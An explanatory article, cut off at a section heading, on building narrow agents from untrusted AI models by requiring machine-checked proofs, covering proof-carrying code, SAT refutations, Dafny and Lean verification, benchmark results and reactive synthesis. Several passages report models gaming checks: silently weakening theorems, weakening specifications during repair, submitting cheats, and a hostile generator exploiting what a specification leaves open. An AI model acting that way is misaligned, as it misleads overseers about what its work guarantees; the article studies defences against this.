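# Using an untrusted general AI model to build narrow agents with verifiable guarantees

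## How can an artifact be trusted when its maker is not?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, circuit or control system meets a written requirement. For decades, specialists wrote these proofs by hand and used a computer to check them. General AI models can now write both the programs and the proofs about them. People can therefore use work from an untrusted model if the model supplies a proof with each piece of work and an independent program confirms the proof.

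The untrusted system, called the generator, proposes an artifact, which may be a program, a controller, a policy or compiled code. People have already written a specification, which states in a formal language what the artifact must do and what it may assume about its environment. The generator also provides a certificate, which is evidence, such as a proof, that the artifact meets the specification. A much simpler program, the checker, then accepts or rejects the artifact. A narrow agent is an artifact that acts on its own within one fixed task, with fixed inputs, outputs and powers, such as a controller that opens and closes a single valve.

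This works because checking a solution can take far less ability than finding it. Splitting a large number into its two prime factors can take a computer years, but anyone can multiply the factors and compare the result with the original number. The person checking does not need to know how the factors were found or whether the finder is honest.

The guarantee has the form of an implication:

> If the checker is sound, and it accepts artifact *a* with certificate *c* for specification *S*, then *a* satisfies *S*.

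A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim. Soundness does not depend on who made the artifact or its certificate. It covers every possible artifact and certificate, including those designed to mislead the checker, whereas a good test score covers only the cases that the testers tried.

A checker is complete if it never rejects a claim that is true and properly evidenced. Completeness matters less for safety than soundness does, since a checker that rejected everything would be sound but useless. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a set of checkers that AI agents wrote and proved correct. It deliberately leaves completeness out of its goals because wrongly rejecting a certificate reduces coverage but doesn't affect soundness.

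AI safety researchers care about the implication because it holds whatever a general model's aims are, and those aims are hard to establish by any present method. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, proposes building safety on such proofs. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that a proof checker can be written in 300 lines of Python.

### A refutation in two steps

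Philipp gives a very small example from propositional logic, in which *x* and *y* can each be true or false. There are four clauses:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

No choice of values makes all four clauses true. With two variables this is easy to check, because there are only four combinations and each clause excludes one of them. But every further variable doubles the number of combinations, and with fifty variables there are about a thousand trillion. Programs called SAT solvers use clever methods to search such large spaces. If a solver finds values that work, those values are the certificate, and anyone can check them by putting them into the clauses. A solver that answers "unsatisfiable" has no such values to show, so it has to supply a refutation, which is a proof that no values work.

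A refutation is a list of new clauses, each of which follows from the earlier ones. It ends with the empty clause, which has no members and so can never be true. Each new clause comes with a hint that lists the earlier clauses to use, in order.

| Step | New clause | Hint | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | *x* | 1, 2 | Assumes that *x* is false. Clause 1 then forces *y* to be true. With these values clause 2 is false, so the assumption fails and *x* must hold. |
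| 6 | (empty) | 5, 3, 4 | Assumes nothing. Clause 5 forces *x* to be true, clause 3 forces *y* to be true, and clause 4 is then false. |

The checker follows the hint without making any choices. It takes each clause in order and strikes out the members already known to be false. Exactly one member must remain in every clause but the last, where none may remain. The checker records each remaining member as true, and it rejects the step if any clause leaves the wrong number. An older certificate format, DRAT, lists the new clauses without hints, so the checker must search for the clauses to use. The hinted format, LRAT, removes that search, and the resulting checkers are small enough for people to prove them correct.

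Soundness can be seen directly here. Any values that make the earlier clauses true must also make each accepted clause true, because the checker has just watched the opposite assumption collapse. No values make the empty clause true. So if the checker reaches it, no values satisfied the original four. (LRAT also permits a kind of step that preserves only the existence of a solution, and the argument then needs a small change.)

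Now suppose a generator tries to refute only the first three clauses, which are all satisfied when *x* and *y* are true. The checker accepts step 5 as before, and clauses 5 and 3 again make *x* and *y* true, but no remaining clause contradicts these values. The checker will not reach the empty clause, whatever hints or extra steps the generator writes.

Many questions about software can be put in this form. To check whether any input makes a program read memory it should not, engineers write a formula that describes such an input. A refutation of the formula shows that no such input exists. For formulas over numbers, arrays and similar data, they use an SMT solver, such as z3, instead of a SAT solver, and its certificates must also justify arithmetic steps. These certificates can be very long, but the checker stays small and checking them takes little ingenuity.

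### Mistaken, rewarded for passing, or hostile

People call a generator untrusted for different reasons. It may be error-prone. It may have been trained with rewards for passing the check, so that it tends to produce whatever passes, including work that doesn't do what was intended. Or it may be hostile and build the artifact to serve its own aim.

Philipp designs for agents that make mistakes or game their objectives. Such an agent might weaken a specification until it is trivial, leave out an awkward part of a proof, or report a success that no check supports. Philipp requires the design to hold against an agent that behaves like an adversary rewarded for a passing verdict, but does not assume targeted malice. The reference manual for Lean, a programming language also used to write and check proofs, distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and classes unreviewed AI-generated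 proofs as malicious.

The implication covers all three cases because it holds for every artifact and every certificate, but its premises are more likely to fail in some cases than in others. A generator that only makes mistakes would find a flaw in the checker only by luck. One that tries thousands of times for a reward is effectively searching for such flaws, and some do exist. The developers of Lean (2026) fixed a soundness bug in its core in July. The same search will also find any way to substitute an easier claim. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (zoep, 2026) reports that language models sometimes silently weaken the theorem they have been asked to prove. For high-risk cases, the Lean manual therefore calls for a person to write the theorem separately, in a trusted environment, and for a tool to compare it with the theorem that was proved.

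A hostile generator poses a further problem that better checking does not solve. The implication establishes only that *a* satisfies *S*. The generator can produce an artifact that fully satisfies *S* and use whatever *S* leaves unspecified for some other purpose.

### Small kernels and certifying algorithms

The idea is much older than its use on AI. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) describes Automath, which the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn conceived in 1968, as the first theorem prover that actually worked. Robin Milner developed a proof-checking program called LCF at Stanford in 1972 (Gordon, *From LCF to HOL*). Both led to today's proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, in which a small kernel checks every proof step.

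The two founders gave different answers to the question of who checks the proof. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares them. A system meets the de Bruijn criterion if it stores the whole low-level proof, so that an independent program can check it later. Someone who doesn't trust the proof at all can write that program themselves, and then has to trust only their own code and the logic.

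Milner's machine had little more than a megabyte of memory, and stored proofs filled it, so his next system, Edinburgh LCF, kept only the theorems. It represented them with an abstract data type, a kind of data that the rest of a program can create and use only through a fixed set of operations. The type was "theorem" and the operations were the logic's inference rules, so the only way to obtain a theorem was to apply the rules. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019) point out in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* that tactics, the programs people write to search for proofs, lie outside the kernel, the code that implements this type. A faulty tactic may therefore fail to produce a theorem, but it cannot produce a false one. The same is true of an AI model that writes proofs for such a system.

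The difference between the two designs matters when the generator is untrusted. LCF does not store the proof, so, as Paulson notes, a sceptic must trust the kernel that ran it. Under the de Bruijn criterion, the stored proof is a certificate that a suspicious recipient can run through a second checker from another source.

Algorithm designers came to the same idea from a more practical side. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns, with each output, a witness that this particular output is correct. One of its examples is deciding whether the points of a network can be given two colours so that every link joins points of different colours. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, while a certifying program that answers yes also returns the colouring. If it answers no, it returns a closed loop with an odd number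 of links, which proves the answer because two colours cannot alternate around such a loop.

To accept a "no", the user has to understand only why an odd loop rules out a colouring. Only the program's designer needs the deeper fact that every uncolourable network contains an odd loop, which ensures that the program always has a witness to offer. Similarly, a person can check a generator's certificate without being able to follow how the generator found it. McConnell and colleagues count more than a hundred certifying algorithms, and observe that a formal proof of the checker may be feasible where a proof of the full program is not.

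A witness of this kind certifies only one answer, so each new answer needs its own. This works for a tool whose user can wait for each check. A narrow agent that has to act thousands of times a second needs a certificate that covers the program on all inputs and that someone can check once, before the program runs.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee built such a system in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). They worked with the kernel of an operating system (not the kernel of a proof assistant), where it can be useful to run a stranger's machine code at full speed inside the kernel's own memory. Their procedure has five steps.

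1. The owner of the system publishes a safety policy. It contains a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula, the safety predicate; a set of proof rules; and a precondition, which states what the system guarantees when it calls the program.
2. The stranger writes the program, computes its safety predicate and proves it.
3. The stranger sends the machine code and the proof together in one file.
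4. The owner's system extracts the code, computes the safety predicate again for itself, and checks that the proof is a proof of exactly that formula.
5. If so, the system runs the code, with no further checks during execution.

In the simplest of their examples, the system keeps a table in which each entry has a tag followed by a data word. Foreign code receives the address of one entry, *r*. It may read both words, and it may write the data word, at address *r* + 8, only if the tag is not zero. The foreign program has seven instructions and adds one to the data word when it is allowed to. To obtain the safety predicate, the procedure works backwards from the last instruction: every read adds the condition that its address is readable, every write adds the condition that its address is writable, and a branch splits the formula into cases. After simplification the result is:

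> For every *r* and every memory state that meet the precondition, the addresses *r* + 8 and *r* + 8 − 8 are readable, and if the word at *r* + 8 − 8 is not zero, then *r* + 8 is writable.

The "+ 8 − 8" appears because the program reaches the tag indirectly. The proof has to show that *r* + 8 − 8 equals *r*. On a real machine, this holds only if *r* is a valid 64-bit value, which the precondition states. The rest follows directly from the precondition. The check took 1.4 milliseconds.

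Necula and Lee then wrote four packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. Their theorem prover, which they call a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, and a checker of about five pages of C verified it in 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters also ran about ten times as fast as the usual interpreted filters because they needed no tests at run time.

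Step 4 protects the owner against tampering. If somebody alters the code, its safety predicate will normally change, and the old proof will no longer match it. If somebody alters both the code and the proof and the check still succeeds, the altered code is also safe. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, contrasts this with a cryptographic signature, which shows only who made the program, and even trusted people make errors and occasionally act maliciously.

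The scheme's weak point was that proofs were hard to produce. Necula and Lee named automatic proof generation as one of the most serious obstacles to wide use, and their own filters had no loops, which are harder to reason about. AI models have changed this. *Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) recasts the scheme with a language model as the stranger and a user with little computing power as the owner. In its single small case study, GPT-4's first attempt produced file-handling code and a proof that the code avoided a common security weakness. By February 2026, the compiler developer who writes as zoep had used a model to produce a 7,800-line correctness proof for a step of a compiler in about four days; a comparable proof had taken several months by hand. zoep gave the model occasional guidance in plain language and wrote none of the proof code.

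### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem seems to be an obstacle to checking a program whose maker is not trusted. It shows that if some programs' behavior has a property and others' lacks it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. Safety is one such property. For any harmless program *P*, one can write a new program that runs *P* and then does something forbidden. The new program is unsafe exactly when *P* eventually stops. A procedure that always judged safety correctly could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

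In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply Rice's theorem to AI and conclude that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They add that an unlimited number of provably aligned systems can still be built from proven parts. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge makes a similar point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which answers a paper that derived the impossibility of AI safety from the same theorem. The theorem is about arbitrary programs, but engineers are interested in particular ones, which they can write to be easier to verify.

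The theorem does not rule out a checker, because the checker only decides whether *c* is a valid proof that *a* satisfies *S*. This is easier than deciding whether *a* satisfies *S*, since the checker only has to compare each step of a finite text with the rules. If it accepts *c*, then *a* satisfies *S*, but a rejection shows only that *c* is not a valid proof. Some programs that satisfy *S* have no proof in the given logic, and others have proofs that the generator failed to find. Even a complete checker rejects these programs, because completeness concerns only claims submitted with valid proofs.

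The generator must therefore produce artifacts that are provable as well as good. It chooses the artifact and the proof together, so it can choose ones that are easier to prove. The packet-filter policy allowed programs to jump only forwards, which guarantees that they stop. Necula and Lee note that where a proof is hard to find, the programmer can insert an extra test, such as a check that an address is in range just before using it. The test slows the program a little but makes the proof much easier.

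None of this helps verify the general model itself. Nobody built it to make a proof possible, and it comes with no certificate, so the theorem still fully applies to the question of whether the model is safe. The method lets people use the model's products while that question remains unanswered.

### What the guarantee is relative to

Every guarantee of this kind is relative to three things: the specification, the model of the environment, and the trusted computing base.

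The packet filters satisfied a specification that covered memory and termination but not the filter's answer, so a filter that threw away every message would have passed. More recently, de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. The theorem is that for any data under one gibibyte (2³⁰ bytes), at every compression level, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. This strong result covers more inputs than anyone could test, but two functions that left the data untouched would also satisfy it, since it does not require the compressed data to be smaller.

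The model of the environment is what the proof assumes about the world outside the artifact. Necula and Lee reasoned about a simplified processor and left out its caches, timing and interrupts, because a full description would have been complex and hard to trust. They also assumed that the system calls the filter with valid addresses. Such assumptions are harder to guarantee outside a computer. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends proof-carrying code to single answers from AI systems, such as a tax calculation, but places the authenticity of the inputs out of scope. A proof can show that the tax follows from the declared income, but not that the declaration is true.

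The trusted computing base is all the software, hardware and human judgement that must be right for the guarantee to hold. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues count the logic, the safety predicate and the checker as the code that people must explicitly trust in proof-carrying code. The base also includes the processor and the compiler that translated the checker. Philipp's list for the AI-written checkers is longer. It includes the kernel of Isabelle, the tools that turn its definitions into running code, the programs that read the input files, and the people who reviewed the specifications, but not the agents that wrote the code and the proofs.

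## How is a program written by an untrusted model checked?

Unlike Necula and Lee's packet filters, most useful programs have loops, and their users want the right answer as well as safe use of memory. To check such a program, a verifier needs a specification of the right answer and an invariant for every loop, which is a statement that holds before and after each pass through the loop.

### Contracts and verification conditions

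Programmers usually specify a function with a contract. Its preconditions are what the function may assume about its inputs, and its postconditions are what must be true of its result. Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, introduce Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. With the variables renamed, it reads:

```
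method Max(x: int, y: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= x && m >= y
  ensures m == x || m == y
{
  if x >= y { m := x; } else { m := y; }
}
```

The first `ensures` line requires the result to be at least as large as both inputs. The second requires it to equal one of them, which rules out a function that returns |*x*| + |*y*|. There is no precondition, because the function must work for all whole numbers.

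The verifier turns the program and its contract into one formula. Like Necula and Lee's procedure, it works backwards from the postcondition to compute the weakest precondition, which is true in exactly the starting states from which the code finishes and satisfies the postcondition.

1. The first branch sets *m* to *x*. Putting *x* in place of *m* in the postcondition gives "*x* ≥ *x*, *x* ≥ *y*, and *x* = *x* or *x* = *y*", which simplifies to *x* ≥ *y*.
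2. The second branch sets *m* to *y*, and the same replacement simplifies to *y* ≥ *x*.
3. The first branch runs only when *x* ≥ *y*, and the second only when *x* < *y*. The weakest precondition is therefore "if *x* ≥ *y* then *x* ≥ *y*, and if *x* < *y* then *y* ≥ *x*".

The verification condition is the claim that the contract's precondition implies this formula. Dafny passes the condition to the SMT solver Z3, which searches for values that make it false. No such values exist here, so Dafny accepts the program. If the generator had mistakenly written `x <= y` in the test, the formula would begin "if *x* ≤ *y* then *x* ≥ *y*", and *x* = 0, *y* = 1 would make it false.

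### Loop invariants

The backward calculation gets stuck at a loop, because the verifier does not know how many times the loop will run. The generator therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, give the example of a binary search in a sorted list of *n* numbers. Its first half finds the first position whose entry is not smaller than a target:

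```
lo = 0;  hi = n
while lo < hi:
    mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2
    if nums[mid] < target:  lo = mid + 1
    else:                   hi = mid
```

The invariant is that 0 ≤ *lo* ≤ *hi* ≤ *n*, that every entry before position *lo* is smaller than the target, and that every entry from position *hi* onwards is not. The verifier checks three things:

- **It holds at the start.** No entries lie before position 0 or from position *n* onwards, so there is nothing to violate it.
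- **Each pass preserves it.** The precondition states that the list is sorted. If the entry at *mid* is smaller than the target, so is every entry before it, and *lo* can safely move to *mid* + 1. Otherwise every entry from *mid* onwards is at least the target, and *hi* can move to *mid*.
- **It gives the postcondition at the end.** The loop stops when *lo* = *hi*. Every entry before that position is then smaller than the target and every later one is not, as the contract requires.

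To show that the loop does stop, the verifier checks that *hi* − *lo* shrinks on every pass and never falls below zero.

Each of these checks concerns at most one pass through the loop, so the verifier can work backwards as before and send the resulting condition to the solver. An invariant can safely come from an untrusted source, because a false one fails one of the first two checks, and one that is true but too weak does not imply the postcondition. Verifiers often reject correct programs because the invariant is too weak.

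### SMT solvers and proof assistants

In Dafny, or in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, the generator writes contracts, invariants and occasional hints, and the solver does the detailed reasoning. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the generator must produce the whole proof, usually as a script of commands called tactics. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prints one simple search in all three languages. The Dafny version needs invariants and one extra assertion. The Verus version also needs explicit conversions between machine integers and mathematical ones. In Lean, the loop becomes a function that calls itself, and the proof spells out why a later entry in a sorted list cannot be smaller than an earlier one.

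Relying on the solver has drawbacks. No procedure can decide every formula that such programs produce, so z3 sometimes runs forever or returns "unknown", and the generator then has to guess which hint would help. The user must also trust z3, a very large program in which researchers have found bugs. By contrast, a small kernel checks a Lean proof, and anyone can recheck the file later. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that a pass in Verus is only the solver's verdict, which nobody can recheck outside Verus.

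### Counterexample-guided synthesis

The problem of automatically writing a program from a specification is much older than language models. Egolf and Tripakis (2026), in *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance*, trace it to the logician Alonzo Church in the 1950s. In one later approach, syntax-guided synthesis, the user supplies a grammar that fixes which programs the search may consider. Counterexample-guided synthesis is one way to run such a search. A synthesizer proposes the simplest program that is correct on every input stored so far, and a verifier looks for an input on which the program breaks the specification. If the verifier finds one, it stores that input and the synthesizer tries again.

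Suppose the specification is the contract of `Max`, and the grammar allows only *x*, *y*, comparisons and if-then-else.

| Round | Stored inputs (*x*, *y*) | Candidate | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | *x* | Fails on (0, 1), where it returns 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | *y* | Fails on (1, 0), where it returns 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | if *x* ≥ *y* then *x* else *y* | No failing input exists |

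A counterexample can rule out more candidates than the one that produced it. The synthesizer can discard every program that returns 0 on the input (0, 1) without calling the verifier. But a candidate that is right on the stored inputs may still be wrong on others. If the grammar also allowed addition, *x* + *y* would come up in round 3, since it gives 1 on both stored inputs, and the verifier would have to reject it with a new counterexample such as (1, 1). The result is correct because the verifier's last check covers all inputs.

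The method's weakness is that the number of possible programs to search grows exponentially with their length. Good synthesizers reduce the search by rejecting partial programs that can't be completed correctly. Egolf and Tripakis give the example of a function that must insert an item into a list. Any program that begins "if the list is empty, return the empty list" is wrong, whatever comes next. Their system also uses a small language model to choose which piece of program to try next. It solved 30 of 32 problems, compared with 22 for their best search without a model and none for the model alone.

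### A language model as the synthesizer

A general AI model can replace the synthesizer. It doesn't need a grammar because it writes a plausible program directly, along with the invariants and the proof. The verifier returns error messages, which may identify a failed invariant or proof step. The rule for accepting a program stays the same.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use a simple version of this loop:

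1. A prompt gives the model the specification in a file with marked gaps for the code and the proof.
2. The model fills the gaps.
3. A script rejects known shortcuts, such as a command that tells the verifier to assume what it should prove.
4. The verifier checks the whole file.
5. If either check fails, the error messages go into the next prompt. The model usually has five attempts.

The model must not be able to weaken the specification while it writes the code. Bakšys and colleagues found that when a model could revise the specification in response to errors, the postconditions grew weaker with each round. Their system, ATLAS, therefore settles the specification first. The code that follows must keep every precondition unchanged, and it may add postconditions but not remove any. ATLAS also tests the specification on examples before fixing it. For a function that recognises palindromes,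 the specification should accept the answer "true" for the word "aba" and reject the answer "false". ATLAS produced 2,751 verified Dafny programs from about 12,800 programming-contest problems. After Bakšys and colleagues trained a small open model on these programs, its success rate at writing verified programs from scratch rose from 15.8% to 65.8% on one benchmark.

Finding the invariant is often the creative part of the proof. Serbanuta and colleagues describe a function that reverses the digits of a number. Its loop keeps two values, the digits still to process and the reversed digits so far. For 123, the successive pairs are (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The specification defines the right answer with a helper function that does the same work on numbers of unlimited size. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the invariant that applying the helper to the current pair always gives the final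 answer, and proved the function correct in about two minutes with roughly 150 lines of Lean. The human-reviewed proof in Verus, which the model had not been shown, uses essentially the same invariant.

A model can also change the program when a proof is too hard. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) centres on this approach, with agents writing the code and the proof together in small steps. Its introductory example is a counter that must read zero when new and one more than before after an increment. An agent might start by storing the count as the length of a list and leave most of the proof as marked gaps. The proof assistant Rocq can check this unfinished file, so the agent can drop a design that doesn't fit before it spends time on the full proof.

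### Results on single functions

Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark, published in September 2025, contains 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. In a typical task, the model has to write a program that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The precondition is that every digit is 0 or 1, and the postcondition is that the result is also a valid binary number and equals the sum. The usually quoted success rates, 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model did considerably worse. Some of the successes also mean less than they seem to, because in a sample of solved tasks that the researchers inspected, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had been badly translated from another language.

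The three languages had different mixtures of tasks, so those rates cannot be compared fairly. To correct this, Zhao and colleagues built AlgoVeri, a set of 77 textbook algorithms, each with the same contract in all three languages. These tasks are also harder than most earlier ones. For example, one task involves a red-black tree, which keeps data in order for fast searching. Proving that one local rearrangement keeps the order is fairly easy, but to prove that a whole insertion is correct, the model must show that the entire tree stays balanced.

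| Benchmark | Who solved the tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, 2025 | At least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Vericoding, 2025 | Best single model in each language | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| AlgoVeri, 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash, up to 15 repairs | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| AlgoVeri, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, up to 8 repairs | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Newer systems score higher. In 2025 the nine models together solved 25% of the vericoding benchmark's 189 Lean tasks from Verina, an earlier collection. By May 2026 Agarwal and colleagues' system had solved 176 of them, or 93%. It also solved 65 of AlgoVeri's 77 problems. The previous best in their comparison was 31, the same as Gemini 3 Flash's score in Dafny. Graph algorithms were among AlgoVeri's hardest problems, but *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (November 2026) reports 37 verified algorithms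 for graphs, geometry and similar subjects, with more than 74,000 lines of Dafny. Small models have improved too. The forum post *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* reports that an open model running on a desktop computer solved 25 of 26 new tasks in SPARK, a verifiable form of the language Ada.

The clearest sign of the change comes from VeriContest, a set of about a thousand programming-contest problems in Rust. When Xie and colleagues released it in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems. Given the code and specification, it produced an acceptable Verus proof in one attempt for only 13.8%. In October, Serbanuta and colleagues translated the programs and specifications into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each.

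Part of this gain came from the method, because Opus 5.5 could submit each proof up to 40 times and run Lean freely between submissions, whereas GPT-5.5 had a single attempt. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task, with up to ten attempts, on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 49, including 18 at the first attempt. It may have seen the published Verus proofs during training, but nobody had written Lean proofs of these theorems before.

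Newer models also made a large difference. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of those it tried, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at medium effort for about 50 cents each.

### Why results differ between languages

Zhao and colleagues classified Gemini 3 Flash's errors over 15 rounds of repair. In Dafny, the model fixed its syntax and type errors within the first few rounds and then worked on logical errors. In Verus, it kept making syntax and type errors until the end, because a Verus program has to satisfy both Rust's rules and the verifier's. In Lean, it often cited theorems that do not exist and had trouble applying real ones.

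The same contract can also require different proofs in different languages. Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, so the proof can ignore overflow, which happens when a result is too large for the space reserved for it. A Verus program uses machine integers, so the generator must prove that every sum and product fits. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that training matters too, since Verus is newer and has fewer examples, and the models' training on Lean was mostly in pure mathematics.

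The late-2026 results suggest that much of the gap came from training and how the models were used. Opus 5.5 attempted 50 long problems in Verus, and for the 47 that were also in the Lean set, it proved every theorem in Lean. Lean's requirement of a complete proof is now a much smaller obstacle for a strong model that can run Lean any number of times.

### Fixes to real software

These experiments started with an existing specification, whereas real repairs usually start with a plain-language complaint about a large program. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) added formal specifications and proofs to the 500 real issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI coding agents.

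In one issue, matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, cut off part of some histograms because it calculated the edges of the chart from a simplified set of points. The specification requires a box that contains every point and touches at least one point on each side. The corrected code calls an existing function that can return all the points. Verifying every existing function that a fix calls, along with everything those functions call, would be impractical, so Ma and colleagues describe what each unchanged function does in an axiom, a statement that the proof may assume. They test the axioms by running the real functions on many inputs.

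They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix the issues, giving it different kinds of help, and counted how many of its fixes passed SWE-bench's hidden tests. The ranges cover three verification tools.

| What the model had | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue and the program | 85.0% |
| Also the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
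| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

Giving the model a correct specification helped a great deal, but having it write its own did not help. In a separate test, 46% to 61% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Most of the others covered only part of the behaviour the issue required.

Ma and colleagues also had language models search for inputs on which the passing fixes in the first row behaved differently from the developers' fix. This reduced the success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%, so nearly a third of the fixes that passed every test differed from the developers' fix on at least one input. By contrast, when the specification was correct, almost every fix that passed the tests also passed verification.

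The guarantee is weaker here than for a single function in Lean, because the proof covers a version of the fix written in the verifier's language, while the program runs a Python version. Language models judged whether the two versions matched, but there is no proof that they do.

### What tests and proofs each show

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, calculate how likely random tests are to miss a rare bug. If a fraction *ε* of inputs trigger the bug, the chance that *k* random tests all pass is (1 − *ε*)^*k*. For a bug that affects one input in 10,000, a thousand tests all pass about 90% of the time. A proof covers every input that the precondition allows.

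One of their examples is a binary search in Java's standard library that contained a bug for nearly a decade. It calculated the middle position as (*lo* + *hi*) / 2, and for very long lists the sum overflowed. The code shown earlier avoids this by calculating *lo* + (*hi* - *lo*) / 2. A proof catches the bug only if it accounts for the limited size of machine integers. Verus would reject the Java formula unless the generator could prove that the sum fits, while Dafny would accept it if the proof used unlimited integers.

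Failure to prove a program correct is also poor evidence that it has a bug. Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for the 189 Verina tasks and then try to prove each one correct or incorrect. It could prove neither for 113 programs that had passed every test, even with up to 50 attempts at each proof.

Tests run the actual program, including parts that the proof only describes. Serbanuta and colleagues proved theorems about Lean translations of Rust programs but had no proof that the translations were faithful, so they ran both versions on 19,555 test cases. The results agreed every time.

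Tests can also reveal mistakes in the specification. Xie and colleagues tested their contracts with deliberately wrong answers and found 60 that accepted some of them. One was for a binary search problem, where the function should return the first and last positions of the target, or −1 twice if the target is absent. The original contract also allowed negative positions such as −9 and −8, so a generator could have written a program that returned these meaningless positions and still given a valid proof that it met the contract.

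Most contracts don't cover speed. A counter that stores its value as the length of a list meets its specification, but it uses more memory with every increment. In AlgoVeri, Gemini 3 Flash's programs passed the Dafny verifier on 55.8% of the problems, but the rate fell to 40.3% after a language model filtered out cheats and programs that used a simpler algorithm than requested. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) treats speed as a separate task, in which an agent rewrites a function and proves that the new version always gives the same result as the old one. On Verina's 189 programs, agents produced 156 such improvements.

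## How is a controller that must react forever checked?

The controller of a lift or a memory bus is a reactive system, a program that reads inputs and sets outputs, step after step, for as long as the machine runs. A proof about `Max` or a binary search concerns the answer that the function returns, but a reactive system never returns an answer, so its specification has to describe the whole run.

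### Church's problem

In 1957 Alonzo Church asked for a method that takes a requirement on a circuit's inputs and outputs and either builds a circuit that meets it or determines that none exists. Researchers now call this task reactive synthesis. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* traces it from the first solutions in the 1960s to practical tools.

The usual approach treats the task as a game between the controller and its environment, which is everything outside the controller. At each step the environment chooses the inputs, and the controller sees them and chooses the outputs. The controller wins if the infinite sequence of inputs and outputs satisfies the specification. A winning strategy is a rule for choosing outputs that ensures the controller wins whatever inputs arrive. As *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) explains, such a strategy corresponds to a program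 that guarantees the specification. A specification is realizable if the controller has a winning strategy.

Although real environments are rarely adversarial, the game models the environment as an opponent because a controller that copes with the worst inputs also copes with all the others.

### A two-client arbiter

Engineers often write these specifications in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Three are enough here:

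| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G *p* | *p* holds now and at every later step |
| F *p* | *p* holds now or at some later step |
| X *p* | *p* holds at the next step |

The operators can be combined, so G F *p* means that *p* holds infinitely often, because after every step there is another where *p* holds.

An arbiter shares one resource, such as a printer, between two clients. Client 1 asks for the resource with the signal *r1* and the arbiter grants it with *g1*. Client 2 has the signals *r2* and *g2*. The specification has three parts:

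```
G (r1 → F g1)         every request from client 1 eventually gets a grant
G (r2 → F g2)         every request from client 2 eventually gets a grant
G not (g1 and g2)     the two grants never coincide
```

A simple controller satisfies all three by ignoring the requests and granting the printer to each client in turn, so nobody waits more than one step. It also gives the printer to clients that never asked for it, which the specification does not forbid.

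Engineers verify a finished controller with a model checker, a program that searches for runs that break the specification. The alternating controller has two states, A and B, and switches between them at every step. It grants client 1 in A and client 2 in B. Neither state issues two grants, so the third formula holds. A run could break the first formula only by continuing forever without a grant to client 1. Since the controller has finitely many states, that run would have to repeat a loop of states without that grant. The only loop passes through A, so no such run exists. The same argument with B proves the second formula.

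Now suppose a generator proposes a controller that always grants client 1, so it has a loop with no grant to client 2. The model checker returns a counterexample in which client 2 makes a request at the first step and the controller then repeats the same state forever. The counterexample describes an endless run in finite form, and the generator can use it to repair the controller.

The generator doesn't have to send a certificate, because the model checker searches the controller's states itself. But the whole model checker is then part of the trusted computing base, unless it writes out a certificate that a smaller program can check.

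### Requirements that no controller can meet

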